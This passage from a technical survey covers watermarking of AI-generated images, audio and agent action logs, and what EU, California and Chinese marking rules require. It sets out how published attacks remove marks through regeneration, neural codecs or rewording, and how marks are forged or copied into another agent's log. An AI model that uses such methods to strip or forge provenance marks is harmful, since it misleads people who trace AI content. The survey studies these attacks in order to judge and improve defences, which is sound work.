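where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If LΔ equals σ and α is 1%, every possible detector misses at least 91% of marked pictures. If the mark is three times as strong, the guaranteed share falls to 25%.

The attacker needs neither the key nor the method, and can't query the detector. The bound holds even if the detector has the unmarked original. Under the same assumptions, the Gaussian capacity formula limits the payload of the whole picture to about 0.72·(LΔ/σ)² bits. That is less than one bit when LΔ equals σ, and for 32 bits to survive, LΔ must be at least 6.7 times σ.

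These conditions are more demanding than they look, because Δ measures the change over the whole picture while σ is the noise on a single number. A mark that moves each of three million numbers by 2 units has a Δ of about 3,500. If the description is just the pixel values, L is 1, and the 91% guarantee needs noise of 3,500 units on a scale that ends at 255, which would leave no picture to rebuild. With noise of 20 units, the payload limit is still about 22,000 bits. The theorem is strong only where the description greatly shrinks the mark, and it doesn't rule out that some ideal reader could recover a large payload.

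A second theorem shows that if the model can restore a noisy version of the unmarked picture to within some distance of the original, it can do the same with a noisy version of the marked picture, though with a higher chance of failure. When LΔ equals σ, a failure chance of one in a million rises to at most 0.27%. The restored picture therefore looks as good as the model's ordinary restorations, which may not be good enough.

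Existing marks performed much worse than an ideal reader would allow. Zhao and colleagues tested four of them on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures, and regeneration removed three of the four more than 99% of the time. Removing the fourth, StegaStamp, took heavy noise, which somewhat degraded the picture. StegaStamp changes each pixel value by about 10 units, compared with 2 or 3 for the others, so its resistance fits the theory, but it also leaves a visible blur.

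Those tests used image models from 2022 or earlier. Bistroń and Piotrowski observe that this attack gets stronger as generators improve, with no extra effort from the attacker, because a better generator redraws a picture more convincingly. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that the winning entry in a 2024 competition to remove invisible marks relied on regeneration, but that marks normally persist through ordinary editing. Gowal and colleagues claim only that they made SynthID-Image robust to weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models. Kerner and colleagues report that BitMark survives a purpose-built regeneration attack, perhaps because it marks the coarse structure of a picture as well as the detail. They developed BitMark and ran the test themselves, and the mark carries no payload.

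### Marks in what the picture shows

Zhao and colleagues suggest marking the content instead. Their theorem applies only when Δ is small, and a mark that changes a picture's composition can make Δ very large. Tree-Ring changes the picture by altering the starting noise, and its mark survived their regeneration tests. They call it "somewhat 'visible'" because the marked picture differs noticeably from the one the model would otherwise have made, although a viewer who sees only the marked picture can't compare the two.

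Later attacks targeted the starting noise. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, applied a published removal test to Gaussian Shading and three relatives of Tree-Ring. AUC, the chance that the detector scores a marked picture above an unmarked one, fell below 0.1 for all four, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The usual detector fails completely at this level, but the marks can still be detected because the attacked pictures score reliably lower than unmarked ones. The paper's own scheme flags unusually high or low scores. It also varies the mark with the content of each picture, so that an attacker learns less from any one example.

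*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) describes a watermark that doesn't use the starting noise. The provider generates N pictures for each prompt, sorts them by content, and uses a secret key to choose which one the user gets. The mark lies only in this choice, and it is distortion-free because every candidate is equally likely to be chosen when averaged over keys.

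This works only if the model answers the same prompt with pictures that differ in content. Yossef and colleagues call that variety semantic entropy, and define it as

−log Pr(two pictures for the same prompt lie within distance ε)

where an encoder network measures the distance. If one pair in a hundred is that close, the semantic entropy is 6.6 bits. A prompt that fixes every detail of the scene leaves close to none.

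Marking a picture by choosing it from N candidates can't produce strong evidence from that picture alone. The detector flags the chosen picture only if it would flag at least one of the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times the false-positive rate. With 32 candidates and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector catches at most 3.2% of marked pictures. One choice among 32 also carries at most 5 bits, so a 32-bit user number needs at least seven pictures. Combining several pictures from one source gives much stronger evidence. With 32 candidates, AUC rose from 0.920 for one picture to 1.000 for ten. On OpenAI's closed image service, five pictures, each chosen from eight candidates, gave an AUC of 0.978.

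### Recordings

Speech is often stored at 16,000 samples per second. At 0.007 bits per sample, which again allows the attacker a hundred times the hider's budget, a second of speech could carry about 115 bits, and a user number would fit into a third of a second. As with pictures, working systems carry less. WavMark, which Chen and colleagues published in 2023, hides up to 32 bits per second.

AudioSeal, described in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman et al., 2024), carries only 16 bits but is better at finding them. It also uses a trained encoder and decoder. The decoder estimates the probability that each audio sample is marked, using the surrounding sound because one sample is far too little evidence. This makes it possible to find a few cloned words spliced into a genuine recording. The payload can distinguish 65,536 users or model versions.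 In a service with 4.3 billion users, each payload would match about 65,536 of them.

Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds echoes and background noise, and can also shift the samples. If the two devices' clocks differ by 50 parts in a million, a copy at 16,000 samples per second drifts by 8 samples in ten seconds. A watermark reader that relies on each sample's original position then fails in the same way as a text watermark reader does after a deletion.

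Neural codecs, which compress sound to a short code and use a neural network to synthesise it again, do more damage. An uncompressed recording with 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample takes 256,000 bits per second, while a neural codec may use 6,000. In principle, 6,000 bits could easily hold a user number, but the codec is trained to use them for what people can hear. Voice conversion changes the recording even more, because it keeps the words but generates new sound in another person's voice. Both methods resemble regenerating a picture.

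In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer and colleagues (2025) tested four watermarks on speech, music and environmental sounds. Neural codecs were the hardest test, even for watermarks trained with them. Some watermarks also failed after polarity inversion, which multiplies every sample by −1 and normally makes no audible difference. A detector could easily handle this by checking the recording both as received and with its polarity inverted.

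The broadest comparison, *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025), tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of attack in 109 settings, on three collections of recordings. The attacks included ordinary signal processing, physical re-recording and changes made by AI models. No watermark survived all of them.

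## Marking the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as calling software tools, clicking through websites or editing files. Many of these actions leave no text that could hold a watermark. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about someone bookmarking a post with a travel tag, which software may reduce to the commands "bookmarking" and "tagging". The watermarked words are lost, but the choice of commands can still carry a mark if several actions would serve the task equally well.

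### How much a decision can carry

As with tokens, a distortion-free mark can carry at most the entropy of the choice. Four equally likely options give 2 bits, so 16 such decisions could hold a 32-bit user number. If the agent picks one of two options 90% of the time, each decision gives about 0.47 bits, and the number needs at least 69 decisions. At 99%, it needs about 400. These figures assume that whoever reads the mark knows all the options and their probabilities and has a complete record of the agent's decisions.

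A competent agent often has one clearly best action and gives it nearly all the probability. A mark can then carry more information only by making the agent choose a worse action. There are also fewer choices to mark, since an agent may finish a task in ten or twenty steps, while a paragraph contains a hundred or more tokens.

It's easy to misjudge which actions are equivalent. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested marks on agents that repair software. One method, adapted from AgentMark, switched between two ways of reading a file at every opportunity. Both only read the file, but they could show the agent different things. The share of tasks solved fell from 26.3% to 18.4%, and for one combination of agent and model it fell from 28.0% to 4.7%. A sparser mark, which used about 30% of file names, left the overall share at 26.7%.

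### Hiding an identifier in a plan

AgentMark prompts the model to give a probability for every available action. The surrounding software then draws the action from that list, so the method works with closed models available only through an API. The mark preserves the probabilities in the list, which may differ from how likely the model really is to choose each action. In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared asking the model for such probabilities with calculating them from its scores for each option. For the same steps, the entropies from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.13. An agent's capacity therefore depends on how the provider obtains the list.

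Huang and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a ticket-buying agent that has five options: Search (0.40), Book (0.25), Pay (0.15), Check-in (0.12) and Modify (0.08). The system splits this distribution into groups whose members are equally likely. All five actions have a probability of at least 0.08, so the group of five gets a weight of 5 × 0.08, or 0.40. The top four each have at least 0.04 more, so the group of four gets 4 × 0.04, or 0.16. The groups of three and two get 0.09 and 0.20, and Search alone gets the remaining 0.15. Choosing a group according to its weight, and then one of its actions with equal probability, reproduces the original probabilities. Check-in, for example, gets 0.40/5 + 0.16/4 = 0.12.

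The key selects a group of actions, and the payload determines which action in that group the agent takes. In the example, the key selects the group of five, and the payload bits 01, after scrambling with the key, select Check-in. A reader who has the key, the list and the context of the step can find the same group and recover 01 from Check-in. A group of two carries one bit, and Search, which is in a group by itself, carries none. On average this list carries 1.63 bits, less than its entropy of 2.10 bits, because the choice of group carries no payload.

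Logs often have gaps, so AgentMark spreads the identifier across the steps. Each bit it embeds is the parity of a random selection of payload bits, which the key determines. Each surviving bit gives one equation for the payload, whichever step it came from. With ten more equations than payload bits, the payload can be recovered at least 99.9% of the time, so a 32-bit payload needs about 42 surviving bits. Extra equations also reduce false positives, because an unmarked log would have to satisfy them by chance. In simulations with a 128-bit payload, eight extra equations reduced the false positive rate to 0.4%.

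Huang and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and ToolBench, a set of tasks in which agents call real web services. The last column is 32 bits divided by the average payload per task.

| Environment and model | Tasks completed, unmarked | Tasks completed, marked | Bits per step | Bits per task | Tasks for 32 bits, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard tasks, DeepSeek-Chat | 89.5% | 89.3% | 1.19 | 25.5 | 2 |
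| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks, DeepSeek-Chat | 96.8% | 97.5% | 1.34 | 28.4 | 2 |
| ToolBench, DeepSeek-Chat | 59.9% | 59.7% | 0.49 | 4.9 | 7 |
| ALFWorld, standard tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.6% | 67.8% | 2.28 | 80.6 | 1 |
| ToolBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 75.8% | 0.78 | 2.1 | 16 |

The mark had little effect on task success. A green list of actions did more harm. It reduced DeepSeek-Chat's success on the standard ALFWorld tasks to 78.8% and raised the average number of steps from 19.7 to 26.1. An odd word in an essay usually does no further damage, but one poor action can force an agent to take several more to recover.

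On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-Chat completed more of the standard tasks than Gemini and its steps carried about half as many bits, which fits the idea that better agents leave less room for a mark. On ToolBench, however, Gemini was more successful and also carried more bits per step. It finished in under three steps on average, so its payload per task was the smallest in the table. An agent's capacity can therefore fall because it takes fewer steps, as well as because it is more certain about each one.

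The payload on ToolBench was only 8 bits, enough for 256 identifiers. To test recovery from incomplete logs, Huang and colleagues selected 25 runs that were long enough to decode when intact. Their method recovered the identifier from these runs much more reliably than simple repetition did, and pooling several runs helped further. Because of this selection, the test can't show how often an ordinary short run would identify anyone.

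Reading the mark also requires an accurate record of what the agent saw at each step. Huang and colleagues reworded the observations in ALFWorld without changing the facts, then asked the model for new probabilities. The extracted bits matched the originals in only 17% of marked steps. Ji and colleagues found that the published test code had kept each step's key fixed. In AgentMark's design, that key depends on the context, so rewording could cause further losses that the test did not measure.

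### Marking the kind of action

Many action marks also depend on the exact name of each tool, so they fail if somebody renames the tools in a log. To avoid this, Ji and colleagues group actions with similar meanings into clusters, much as semantic text marks group sentences. At each step, the key and the clusters of the previous and current actions determine whether the current action counts as green. The system usually chooses among the green actions that the agent was already considering. The detector counts the green steps and compares that count with the counts it gets using 300 wrong keys.

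This is a zero-bit mark, and unlike AgentMark, it changes the agent's probabilities. Ji and colleagues tested it on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of marked records detected on ToolBench at a 1% false-positive rate. Each record combines 20 runs, and the ranges cover the five models.

| Change to the record | Mark tied to exact names | Mark tied to clusters |
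|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71–84% |
| Tool names and descriptions reworded | 5–17% | 49–66% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% |
| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% |

A mark based on clusters is much easier to detect after rewording than one based on exact names, but harder to detect when the record has not been reworded. On ALFWorld, where each record combined only three runs, the cluster mark was detectable in 92% to 97% of reworded records, compared with at most 1% for the exact-name mark.

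Deleting one step also damages the evidence from later steps, as with text marks that depend on preceding tokens. In tests with one model, using three previous clusters instead of one raised detection from 83% to 98% for intact records but lowered it from 48% to 24% for records with 30% of their steps deleted.

Ji and colleagues also calculate how many steps a payload of L bits would need:

T ≥ L / (η·C·(1 − H(ρ)))

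C is the capacity per step before any damage, ρ is the share of bits that rewording flips, and η is the efficiency of the error-correcting code, which is 1 for an ideal code. Measurements gave a C of 0.632 bits and a ρ of 11.7%. At these values, a 32-bit user number would need at least 106 steps, and a 128-bit identifier at least 422.

Clustering can only reduce the capacity. Suppose an agent has four equally likely tools in two clusters of two. The choice of tool has 2 bits of entropy, but the choice of cluster has 1. If all four tools belong to one cluster, the capacity is zero. In the experiments, clustering kept 42% to 50% of the capacity. Ji and colleagues tried 63 combinations of cluster count and a rule that leaves ambiguous actions unmarked, and all kept less than 60%. Leaving the most ambiguous 18% of steps unmarked halved the error rate, but those steps then carried no payload.

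Clustering reduces capacity in the choices best suited to a mark. An agent can usually switch between two weather services without harming the task, but clustering is likely to put them in the same group. The remaining capacity comes from choices between different kinds of action, where a change is more likely to affect the task. On ToolBench, the marked agent's choice agreed with the unmarked agent's preferred action in 72% to 83% of steps. Ji and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks the marked agents completed, and their ToolBench agents received no results from the tools they called, so the effect on performance in practice is unknown.

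### Forging another agent's record

A mark can also help someone blame the wrong party. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which a shopping agent's vendor disputes a purchase. The operators of gateways and tool servers between the agent and the marketplace may hold many of the agent's logs. If they can work out which actions the key makes more likely, they may be able to forge a log that carries the vendor's mark.

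To test this, Rahaman and colleagues gave an attacker 200 marked ALFWorld logs and 50 unmarked logs whose actions the attacker could change. The attacker knew the method but not the key, and couldn't query the detector. The detector accepted a log only if the claimed owner's key gave stronger evidence than 99.9% of wrong keys would. In a harder test, the detector had to pick the owner from 256 candidates.

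| What the key for each step depends on, besides the secret | Forgeries accepted for the claimed owner, out of 50 | Forgeries traced to that owner among 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and three recent actions | 17 | 8 |
| Three preceding actions | 9 | 4 |
| Kinds of recent observation | 41 | 21 |
| Kinds of recent observation and a new session number | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows imitate how AgentMark and SeqWM, an earlier action mark, derive their keys, but they don't test either system as a whole. The first three designs share a weakness because a recurring context produces the same key and therefore the same preferences among actions. The third design sorts observations into four kinds and uses three at a time, so an observer has only 64 full combinations to learn.

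A session number that changes with every run gives each run unrelated keys, so preferences a forger learned from old runs don't help in a new one. Rahaman and colleagues prove that a forger who has seen only other sessions has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing each test, provided the function that generates the keys behaves like a random one. Across all their experiments, they ran 672 such tests and accepted one forgery, which is consistent with that limit.

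The protection depends on the session numbers being new. When the attacker had already seen logs from the target sessions, the detector accepted 44 of the 50 forgeries and traced 25 to the owner. Someone outside the attacker's control, such as the marketplace, therefore has to issue the numbers and keep a register. Binding the key to a session also makes the mark easier to remove. When the session number was missing or replaced, the detector recognized none of the 50 genuine ALFWorld logs, down from 46.

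The session-bound mark carries an 8-bit owner number. The detector correctly identified the owner from 42 of 50 single runs on ALFWorld and 13 of 30 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. When it combined runs in groups of five, it identified the owner of every group. It never identified a wrong owner or flagged an unmarked log in these tests. But the mark shifts the agent's choices considerably, moving an average of 38% of the probability from some actions to others in the steps that carried a bit. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that marked agents perform as well as unmarked ones.

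Copying a mark is harder to prevent than imitating it. Ji and colleagues found that an attacker could always forge their mark when the clusters were public, even after seeing only one marked log. Keeping the clusters secret cut the success rate to 1.2% in their main setting. But an attacker who could reuse sequences of actions from the owner's logs still succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases, about as often as the detector recognised the owner's own records. The key doesn't prevent this, because the copied actions already contain the mark. Session numbers don't prevent someone from reusing an old log either, although a register could show that the log's number belongs to an earlier run.

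### Signed logs

An operator can avoid the capacity limit by signing the log instead of marking the actions. Each entry can include a digest of the previous entry, so that if an entry is later changed, it no longer matches the digest in the next one. The signature is stored separately from the actions, so the identifier can be any length and the agent can always take the best action. Hiding a common 512-bit signature in the actions would take about 430 steps at AgentMark's 1.19 bits per step.

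Zeng and colleagues recommend signed or hash-chained logs wherever the signatures survive. They designed TrajMark for records that lose their signatures, such as exported datasets, published benchmark runs and excerpts in research papers.

TrajMark hides a 6-bit number, enough to distinguish 64 deployments, in how a coding agent reads files. A key selects some file names, and for each one, the agent's choice between two ways of reading the file gives one equation about the number. The equations depend on file names instead of positions in the sequence of actions, so an inserted action doesn't shift the rest. A result is accepted only if at least ten file names give usable evidence. Zeng and colleagues recovered the number from all 27 batches they tested, each with 50 runs. After they randomly changed 20% of the actions, they recovered it in at least 96% of trials.

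A second part of TrajMark is meant to reveal tampering, as a signed log does. It inserts read-only actions as seals, and the type of each seal depends on the key and the preceding actions. There are only 12 types, so an altered passage still matches its own seal about one time in 12, but further seals cover pairs of passages and the end of the run. The seals revealed 95.5% to 100% of single changes across the agents and models tested. When they located a change, they typically narrowed it to a region of 15 actions, more than a third of an average run. A log with a signature on every entry could identify the exact entry.

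The seals added about seven actions per run for SWE-agent, one of the three coding agents. Across all three, agents with both parts of TrajMark solved 26.9% of tasks and unmarked agents solved 26.3%, a difference well within ordinary variation.

The bigger difference between marks and signatures is who can create them. TrajMark uses the same secret key to write and check marks, so anyone who can check a mark can also produce one for any of the 64 numbers. With a public-key signature, anyone can check the log, but only the holder of the private key can sign it. This matters if the vendor and the marketplace distrust each other. Neither method proves that the original log was accurate, because a dishonest operator can mark or sign a false one.

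### One request or the whole trajectory

A website that an agent visits may receive only a single request, such as an order for a pair of shoes. If the agent chose that action from four equally likely options, the choice carries at most 2 bits, enough to narrow 4.3 billion users to about 1.1 billion. In practice the website's operator learns less, because they don't have the key and don't know what else the agent considered. If the agent compared several shops first, each shop sees only its own part of the trajectory.

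Detectors need much more than this:

| Mark | Payload in the tests | What the reader needs besides the secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 8 bits on ToolBench | Chosen actions, probabilities of all options, and the context of each step |
| Ji and colleagues | None, presence only | Sequence of actions from 20 runs on ToolBench or 3 on ALFWorld |
| Rahaman and colleagues | 8 bits | Observations, options, probabilities, actions and session number, preferably from five runs |
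| Zeng and colleagues | 6 bits | Visible actions and file names, from 50 runs in the main tests |

Usually only the operator has all of this, but an operator with a complete log can look up which user's agent sent the request without reading a mark. An action mark is more useful when a detailed trajectory has left the operator's control and someone later disputes its origin.

Operators also have a commercial reason not to release full trajectories, because published logs can reveal the private instructions behind an agent's work. In *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026), raw logs gave other agents 45% to 67% of the improvement that the instructions themselves would have given. *REDACT* proposes replacing the revealing steps with general descriptions while keeping the evidence an auditor needs. This removed the benefit to other agents, but it could also remove the exact actions that a detector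 needs.

Some requests contain text that can carry a separate mark. A product review that an agent posts might be long enough, but an order number or a click would not be. Huang and colleagues used AgentMark and SynthID-Text together, and could still read the action mark while detecting the text mark in 96.6% of cases. A signed identifier attached to the request could name the operator or user in full, whatever the agent chooses to do, provided that the operator adds it and every service along the way passes it on.

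## What current laws and deployed marks assume

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers only synthetic audio, images, video and text, so it doesn't require a mark on an AI agent's order for a pair of shoes. It requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names, to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the costs and the state of the art. The Article sets no error rate, minimum length or payload.

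The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. Cooley, a law firm, dates the law's entry into force to 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. Providers that breach the duty risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm.

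### Four criteria without numbers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define the four criteria without giving a number for any of them. A solution is effective if it detects the provider's own marks and so helps people recognise the provider's AI content. It is reliable if it tells that content apart from other content under normal conditions, and robust if it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if detection works across providers that use different marking techniques.

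The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions were ready. The web page that hosts them, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered translations by 5 November. Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference, though the Act doesn't require them to.

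The theorems' legal effect depends on the words "technically feasible". The European Commission interprets them objectively, so a small company can't plead that it lacks the resources for a method others can use. But no provider has to use a method that doesn't exist yet or isn't on the market, and the "state of the art" means accepted good practice, not the latest experiments. The proof by Zhang and colleagues that no mark is strong against a capable rewriter therefore doesn't make the law impossible to obey. Providers also don't have to adopt SemField while it remains a research method, even though it survived paraphrase far better than SynthID in tests by Gumma and colleagues. They must, however, update their methods as good practice improves.

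Many outputs with little room for a mark fall outside the duty. The Commission excludes source code (including comments integral to it), single words, image captions and messages that only machines read. It also excludes an agent's web requests, browser actions and intermediate reasoning. It excludes these outputs because it considers them irrelevant to the duty's aim of protecting people from deception, not because of low entropy.

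The Act also exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the input. The Commission's examples include spelling correction and translation. A rewrite that changes a text's style, structure and meaning does need a mark. So if someone runs a marked essay through a rewriting program whose provider obeys the law, the result should carry that provider's mark even if the original mark is gone. A reader could still learn that a machine was involved, though not which one wrote the original. A translation program, however, can destroy the original mark without having to add its own.

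None of this requires a user number. The European Commission says the duty concerns how content came about, not who made it, and cites information about the creator as an example of data that providers should not process for marking and detection. A provider that hid a 32-bit user number in every output would go beyond Article 50(2) and might have trouble justifying the practice under data protection law.

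### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the four criteria into more specific commitments. It was published on 10 June 2026, and signing it is voluntary for companies. The law firm Morais Leitão reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, did the same on 9 July. Signatories can therefore use the Code to demonstrate compliance, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

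The Code requires signatories to mark images, audio, video and text in a file format such as PDF or Word with both digitally signed metadata, which records that AI generated or altered the content, and an imperceptible watermark, which can remain after a file loses its metadata. A signatory may use a single technique instead if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, even though this kind of content has the least room for one.

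The Code's signatories don't have to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens, the length at which Bontcheva and colleagues consider current techniques to have "at least a basic level of reliability". They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. But length is only a rough guide to entropy. If a 200-token text has four equally likely words at every step, its expected detection score under Gumbel sampling is about 417. Unmarked text of that length has an expected score of 200, which typically varies by about 14. If the marked text instead has only 20 places with a choice, each between two equally likely words, its expected score is 210, well within that variation. The Code requires a watermark in both texts, but this kind of detector could find only the first.

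Logs and fingerprints avoid the limits on payload, and the Act's recitals list both among the possible marking techniques. Under the Code, however, they are optional and can't meet the criteria by themselves. A signatory that keeps logs must restrict them to outputs, give users control over what it stores, and delete the records once they have served their purpose. The Code contains no general commitment to keep prompts. An investigator therefore can't assume that a provider complying with the Code has a record of who received a given text.

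The commitment on "non-removal" is narrower than its title suggests. Signatories promise their best efforts to preserve metadata when marked content passes through their own systems, and to forbid users from tampering with it. They also promise not to sell or promote tools for defeating marks. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) summarises the commitment as making marks non-removable to the best of the signatories' abilities. That goes further than the measure's wording, although a separate measure requires watermarks to have some robustness.

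### Detectors for the public

Every marking technique needs a matching detector, and signatories must offer it for free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, researchers and civil society groups can always make unlimited requests for free. The detector's result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, the signatory must also supply a signed record containing a digest of the submitted content and the time of the check.

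If the public may see the content, the public must normally have access to the detector, which also lets an attacker check whether a mark has been removed. Bontcheva and colleagues allow signatories to restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts because the results may mislead ordinary users. They expect this restriction to end once text detection becomes more reliable, so better text marks would also give attackers wider access to detectors. The Code encourages limits on the rate of requests, which would slow an attacker but not solve the problem.

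In the long run, the European Commission hopes for a standard detector that works for every provider and ideally runs on a person's own device. If a mark uses a secret key, such a detector would have to contain the key, and anyone who recovered it could forge marks. A publicly detectable mark avoids this problem but needs thousands of tokens to hold its signature. Until suitable standards exist, providers may run their own detectors online, where the key can stay secret.

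When a provider replaces a detector, the new one must still recognise previously marked content. This is awkward if a key leaks, because the provider has to keep checking for marks made with the old key, which outsiders can now use to mark their own text.

### Robustness tests without a pass mark

Bontcheva and colleagues list the changes that signatories must test. Some, such as noise, compression and word substitution, alter content in place. Others, including cropping, rotation, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrase and repeated translation, move the content or its parts. Others take content out of digital form and back, for example by printing and scanning a page or playing a recording into a microphone. Signatories must also assess deliberate copying, removal, regeneration and modification.

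The list includes paraphrase among "typical processing operations", along with screenshots and file format changes. Tests by Gumma and colleagues showed that paraphrase is among the hardest attacks for a word-level text mark such as SynthID to survive. The list also includes geometric changes to pictures, but one such change defeated the pseudorandom-code mark that Francati and colleagues tested.

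The Code sets no numerical threshold for passing. Signatories measure error rates before and after each change, and for now they may use their own benchmarks and choose which attacks are plausible. Tech Policy Press notes that the Code sets out how to comply before common evaluation standards exist. Two providers could therefore both report that their marks are robust after testing them with different text lengths, paraphrase strengths and false-positive rates.

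For malicious attacks, the Code requires signatories to measure how well their system can verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether someone has tampered with it to misrepresent the content's origin. A digital signature does this well, but a watermark that survives editing does not. If an attacker changes "safe" to "unsafe" in a 1,000-token answer, the detector will still find the watermark, and its score won't reveal the change. If the attacker removes the mark entirely, there is nothing left to verify. An image or a PDF can carry both a signature and a watermark, which make up for each other's weaknesses, but free-form text has only the watermark.

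### One detector for many providers

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They may do this by agreeing on a standard way to query one another's detectors, building a shared detector, adding a public "signpost" to each output that shows which detector to use, or using a comparable method.

Sending every text to every detector increases the number of false positives. If 100 providers each had an independent text mark and a false-positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text would set off at least one detector 63% of the time. To keep that combined rate at 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 unmarked texts. If a detector adds up evidence token by token, a typical marked text would then need to be roughly two and a half times as long to reach the threshold.

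A signpost avoids this by naming the provider directly, and seven bits are enough to distinguish 128 providers. But a signpost has to be readable without a secret, so an attacker can also read it and may be able to remove or imitate it. In text, it would also use some of the entropy that the main mark needs. Bontcheva and colleagues require that any solution include safeguards against misuse and not make other watermarks less robust, but they don't specify how signatories should achieve this.

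### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), adopted in 2024, requires more information in each mark. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its starting date to 2 August 2026. The Act applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. Each output must contain a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The disclosure must give these facts, directly or through a link to a permanent website, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable.

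The link could be a short number. Giving each of ten billion outputs its own number takes 34 bits, which SynthID-O could in principle carry even through the harshest edits Gowal and colleagues tested. A 128-bit identifier, a common length in software, would fit in an unedited picture but would not survive those edits. AudioSeal's payload is too short for either identifier.

California also requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as is technically feasible. This assumes that someone will try to remove it, and the regeneration experiments by Zhao and colleagues show how hard the standard is to meet. Without the feasibility clause, few existing image marks would qualify. The identifier refers to the content rather than the user, and the free detection tool that providers must offer must not reveal personal information. A provider that also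 kept logs might be able to connect the identifier to an account, but the Act's marking rule doesn't require it to.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, rely mainly on visible labels and metadata. Providers must state in a file's metadata that the content is synthetic and include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and label the content accordingly. If the metadata is missing, a platform may still label the content as suspected AI output when it finds other traces of generation.

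The Measures ban anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. A user may ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. In those cases Chinese law links content to a person through the provider's records, so the link doesn't depend on how much entropy the output has.

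### Whether the laws presume something to extract

Li and colleagues argue that marking laws assume an output contains something that can be extracted. The wording of the European Commission's guidelines gives this some support, since it defines machine-readable marks as ones that software can "easily identify, recognise and extract" without human help. But the detector only has to report whether AI generated or altered the content, and providers don't have to record the content's full history. Under the Code, the names of the company and system are optional additions to the metadata, and a detector has to display extra information only if the mark contains it. A zero-bit watermark, which has no message to extract, can therefore satisfy the European rules.

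The claim fits California's law better, because a detector there must recover specific facts about the system and the output. It also fits China's, but there the information to extract is in an ordinary metadata field, which isn't subject to the capacity limits on hidden marks.

The table shows the task that each main demand implies. None of the three sets of rules requires the mark itself to identify the user.

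| Legal demand | Task | Attacker it supposes | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act: outputs detectable as AI-made | Detection | Unspecified | Unavoidable misses when the model has few possible wordings |
| EU Code: watermark in free-form text of at least 200 tokens | Detection | None | Entropy, which can be low even in long texts |
| EU Code: survival of cropping, paraphrase and re-recording | Detection | Ordinary user who isn't targeting the mark | Lost alignment; after a full rewrite, at most the information in the meaning |
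| EU Code: resistance to removal and regeneration | Detection | Adaptive attacker, often with access to a detector | No strong mark against an attacker who can judge quality and make suitable small changes |
| EU Code: signs of tampering or copying | Detection of forgery | Forger | A robust mark survives small changes of meaning, and a copied passage keeps its mark |
| EU Code: detection across providers | Detection, and attribution to a provider | None | False positives add up; anybody can read a signpost |
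| EU Code, optional: which parts AI changed | Localisation | None | Short passages contain too little evidence |
| California: system, version, time and identifier | Extraction | Someone deliberately removing the mark | Payload that survives editing and regeneration |
| China: provider and reference number in metadata | Extraction | Someone deleting or forging the label, which the rules forbid | No capacity limit, but metadata is easy to lose |

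### Claude's mark in December 2026

Anthropic has signed the Code as a provider of both AI models and AI systems. Its text mark, a version of SynthID-Text without a payload, does only the first task in the table. On 3 December 2026, the day after the transition ended, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that support the mark, including several released before August.

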